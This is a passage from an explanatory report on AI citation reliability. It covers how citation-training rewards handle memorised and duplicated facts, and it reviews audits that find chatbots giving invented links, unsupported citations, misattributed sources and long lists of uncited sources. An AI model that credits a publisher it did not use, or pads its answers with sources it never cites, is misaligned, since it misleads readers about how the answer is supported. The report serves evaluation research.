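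When a passage repeats what the model already knows, removing it has little effect. If the model states a date with probability 0.90 with the passage and 0.85 without it, SelfCite gives a correct citation a reward of only 0.06, compared with 2.25 in the Harrison example. The likelihood reward in *CTRL-RAG* would probably be zero, because the change should fall below its threshold. These low scores are wrong if the model did read the date in the passage. PRGB avoids the problem by removing useful memories, but developers can't do that in ordinary use. SOAR and the method of Shen and colleagues make remembered facts visible but don't establish which source the model used.

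A different problem arises when several passages each contain the fact. In the earlier example, a model states a date with probability 0.95 when it has two such passages, 0.93 with one and 0.40 with neither. SelfCite gives a reward of zero for citing one passage, because the other keeps the probability at 0.93, and a reward of 0.86 for citing both. The reward therefore favours citing every copy, even if the copies are reprints of one news story. CTRL-RAG removes only one document at a time, so it would detect almost no dependence on either passage. Proof-of-Use replaces only the cited results, so an uncited copy could keep the agent's verdict at "helpful" and lower the agent's reward. None of the papers tests its reward on duplicate passages.

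The papers address misreading more fully. Suppose a model reads both of the Harrison dates but subtracts wrongly and writes 24. SelfCite could still give a high reward for citing the dates, because the wrong answer depends on them, but that reward wouldn't teach the model to subtract. CTRL-RAG's combined reward is zero for a wrong answer, and Proof-of-Use, SOAR and VERITAS also reward correct answers. Rewarding correctness requires training questions with known answers.

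A reward for relying on a document can do harm if the document is wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize a model for correctly contradicting a false document. *SOAR* tested a related case by replacing good evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory. SOAR's average accuracy fell by 1.9 points and Search-R1's by 3.9.

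## How often citations fail in public AI systems

Most of the models in the earlier sections were research models, but several groups have also audited the chatbots and search assistants that the public uses. They found links that lead nowhere, real pages that don't support the claim, citations of the wrong source, and answers with no citation. The failure rates vary widely, partly because each audit counts something different.

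*Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit that covers several of these failures. Just Facts, a research institute that publishes on US public policy, gave 100 multiple-choice questions to the paid versions of four chatbots: ChatGPT (version 5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each question targeted a falsehood from the political left or right, such as the claim that the US spends more per school pupil than any other country. Just Facts also asked for the web addresses of the chatbots' sources and received 419 links, about one per answer.

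| What Just Facts found at the link | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A page that supports the answer | 192 | 46% |
| No page, and no trace of one in the Internet Archive or Google | 86 | 21% |
| No page, but some trace of an earlier one | 18 | 4% |
| A page that doesn't answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 18 | 4% |
| A page that says the opposite | 15 | 4% |
| A page that is itself false | 13 | 3% |

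The share of good links was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok.

Just Facts wrote the questions, decided the right answers and judged the links, so its views could have affected the results, especially the count of false pages. However, it set its measures in advance and published the chatbots' replies. A bigger problem is that it uploaded all 100 questions in one spreadsheet. Gemini couldn't read the file at first and answered questions that nobody had asked. Someone who asks one question at a time might get better links.

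### Invented and broken links

Models seem to produce far fewer bad links when they work through a search tool. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on 130 research questions in May 2026. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. Some links failed because of paywalls or slow servers, so invented links were even rarer than failed ones.

The researchers built their own search agent, so these figures don't show that links in consumer products are equally good. But they suggest why the chatbots in the Just Facts test did so badly. An agent that has just opened a page can copy its address, but a model that answers from memory has to reconstruct the address and may write one that looks plausible but is wrong.

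*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest audits of news answers, also found invented links. The European Broadcasting Union ran the audit with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which they then rated. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced convincing links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial subjects.

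Issues & Insights quotes a 2026 study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 peer-reviewed biomedical papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. The same study cites earlier estimates that 30% to 69% of the biomedical references that language models generate are fabricated. Those estimates concern references in general, so they don't show how often a chatbot with a search tool invents a link.

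### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link to a page on the right subject often fails to support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* scored the three properties separately, using a judge model for relevance and support. These are some of its results, in percent:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
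| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a relevant page, but by this judge's standard the page supports the claim it is cited for less than half the time.

Cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls (searches or page visits), the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think that too much material overwhelms the models.

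The scoring may explain part of the fall. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence in that passage. If more research leads a model to write longer passages between citations, its score will fall even if each citation supports the sentence next to it.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran 303 questions through nine public search and research tools. They used scripts to operate the tools in a web browser because the developer interfaces didn't return everything they needed. More than half of the questions were one-sided debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table gives percentages for six of the tools in August 2025.

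| Tool | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| You.com deep research | 72.3 | 74.6 | 66.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 | 32.6 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4 | 58.9 | 51.7 |

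GPT-5 appears twice, with very different results, so a model's name alone says little about how well a product cites.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had any support. That would mean nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Gemini's citation accuracy is also 40.3% in the paper's text, ten points lower than in the table. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The audit is good evidence that support was poor in most of these products, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

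### The wrong source

A working link can still credit the wrong publisher. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools identify the sources of news excerpts, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still invented links, and they often cited syndicated or copied versions instead of the originals. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

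A syndicated copy usually contains the same words as the original, so it supports a claim just as well. Citing the copy mainly harms the original publisher, which loses credit and visitors. Naming the origin of a quotation is a different task from answering a question, so this test doesn't show how often the tools' ordinary answers cite copies.

False credit does more harm when the named publisher never said what the answer attributes to it. In the EBU audit, 54% of Gemini's answers made an incorrect or unverifiable claim about a source, typically by writing "according to" a broadcaster while linking to a different source or giving no link. The rate for the other assistants was 4% or less. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. The test may have contributed to this, because every question began with a request to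 use the broadcaster's sources where possible. Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its sources.

Other sources were real and correctly named but unsuitable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, an article in The Straits Times, describes a test from May 2026 in which the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. The rate was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Not all of these citations are errors, because a state outlet can be the right source for its government's position.

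Choosing reputable sources doesn't solve the problem either, because a credible page is little help if it doesn't settle the question. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with a search tool had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, but the models were still poor at checking facts. When the researchers supplied selected evidence, the best setup's F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

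### Missing citations and unused sources

In the EBU audit, 42% of Gemini's answers gave readers no link to a specific page to check. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU and requested sources, Gemini replied that such a well-known fact didn't need one. Leaving out a source is reasonable for some facts, and *CiteEval* made a similar argument about sentences that need no citation, but a system should provide sources when the user asks for them.

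Other products list many sources they don't use, which can make an answer look thoroughly researched to readers who don't open the links. You.com's deep research tool listed 57 sources per answer on average but didn't cite two thirds of them. Perplexity gave NRK 19 links in an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three. For a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak from 2012.

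A product can also fail to cite good evidence that it found. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted every pair of a statement and a listed source that supports it. GPT-5's web search cited the source for the statement in only 18% of these pairs. This measure is demanding, since a statement with four supporting sources doesn't need four citations, but the result shows that better search wouldn't fix every missing citation.

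### Citation quality and accuracy

Products with better citations did not clearly give more accurate answers. In the EBU audit, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 15% for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini, but the share with significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four products. In the Just Facts test, the share of good links ranged from 32% to 57%, but the published percentages imply that each chatbot got 80 to 84 of the 100 questions right.

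These comparisons are between whole products, so within each product, answers with good citations could still be more accurate than the rest. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of answers about US elections, found no clear correlation between citation habits and accuracy. Answers from Meta's Muse Spark that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were similarly accurate, although they cited very different numbers and types of sources.

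Forum AI says that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. This would be more worrying than if the two were unrelated, but Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and the other audits don't show this pattern.

One likely reason for the weak relationship is that models can answer many questions from memory, whatever page they cite.

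### Audits repeated over time

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which rated answers from the same four assistants in two rounds about six months apart. According to the EBU, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

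NewsGuard (2025) found the opposite trend with a different measure. It asks ten chatbots about false claims in the news and counts how often they repeat them. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU. If both figures are shares of all questions, false claims rose from about 26% of answers to 35%, and about half of the increase in the overall rate came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. NewsGuard's measure doesn't test citations, so it doesn't contradict the BBC's findings on sourcing.

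Newer models aren't always better at citing. *Cited but Not Verified* tested every model in the same way and found that citation support fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4. It rose from 52% to 59% between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

Answers also change from day to day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots were usually right, but several gave the correct year for England's last major football trophy (2025, won by the women's team) on some days and 2022 on others. An audit that asks each question only once could therefore make a product look more or less accurate than it usually is. In an earlier test, Full Fact (2026)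 found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on them, so publishing a good source doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it.

### Why the figures don't share a scale

The main audits of citations, newest first, measured the following:

| Audit | Systems and sample | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Facts, August 2026 | Four paid chatbots, 419 links | Links that exist and support the answer | 46% |
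| *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026 | 14 models in one research agent, 130 questions | Cited claims that the page supports | 24–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Nine search and research tools, 303 questions | Citations that support their statement | 31–79% in the six tools above |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Four free assistants, 2,709 answers | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
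| Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025 | Eight search tools, 1,600 queries | Correct headline, publisher, date and address | Frequent invented links and copies |

Just Facts counted links, but the EBU counted answers. An answer with many citations has more chances to fail. If 5% of citations are bad and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with ten citations will contain at least one bad citation.

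The audits also treat missing pages differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the links and left them out of their calculations. Just Facts counted its 104 missing pages, and leaving them out would have raised its result from 46% to 61%. A product that often invents links could therefore do well on the first audit and badly on the second.

Failure rates also depend on the questions asked. Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems was 47% in the BBC's part of the EBU study and 72% across all the broadcasters, for the same product in the same weeks. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reporting. The best systems got about 95% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, whereas the EBU found a significant problem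 in 45% of answers. Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models, but they also used multiple-choice questions, while the EBU's journalists judged whole answers, including sourcing and context. Even the best chatbots in the newer study did much worse when a question contained a slightly wrong assumption, as readers' questions often do.

### What readers do with citations

Bad citations matter more because most readers say they don't check them. The Brussels Times reports that in a UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of users said they click a chatbot's links to verify its answer. The figure was 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. These rates are self-reported, and the true ones could be lower.

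The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* gives a much smaller figure. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in 27 countries and regions said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder describes the 4% as a share of active chatbot users in its summary, but as a share of all respondents in its text. Only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the rate among chatbot users could be several times higher.

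Users seem to be influenced more by a familiar source name than by the chance to check the source. In the UK survey, 90% of users said they would believe a chatbot's answer if they recognized the source as trustworthy, compared with 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and 10% for one they distrusted. About a third said they would look no further if they highly trusted the source (35%) or highly distrusted it (32%). In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) presents the survey as evidence that publishers are crucial to making AI answers plausible. Publishers have an interest in that conclusion because they sell AI companies access to their articles.

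Relying on a trusted name makes sense if the citation is correct. It works badly when a chatbot writes "according to CBC News" above five links to other sites, because the readers who trust CBC most have the least reason to check the links. Errors can also harm the publisher. In BBC research that the EBU quotes, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

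Surveys can't show whether a citation makes people believe an answer they would otherwise doubt. The closest evidence is an experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which even random citations raised trust. They varied the citations but not the accuracy of the answers, so how much citations raise trust in wrong answers is still unknown. A direct test would show people the same false answer with no citation, an irrelevant one, or one from a publisher they trust, and record who believes it and who opens the link.
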